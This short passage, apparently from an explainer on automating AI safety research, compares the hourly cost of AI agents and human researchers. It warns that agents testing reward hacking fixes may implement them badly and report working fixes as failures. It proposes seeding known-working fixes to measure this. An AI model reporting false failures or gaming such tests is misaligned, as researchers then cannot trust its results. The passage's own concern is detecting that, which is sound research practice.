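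Automated research could make repeated tests cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. In an earlier project, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of automated research, or $22 an hour including model training.

Tests run by agents are useful only if the agents carry them out properly. An agent that implements a reward hacking fix badly could record a failure that looks genuine. If it had a 50% chance of recognising a working fix instead of 80%, it would reject an average of five out of ten working fixes instead of two. Researchers could check for this by including fixes they already know work and counting how many the agent reports as failures.
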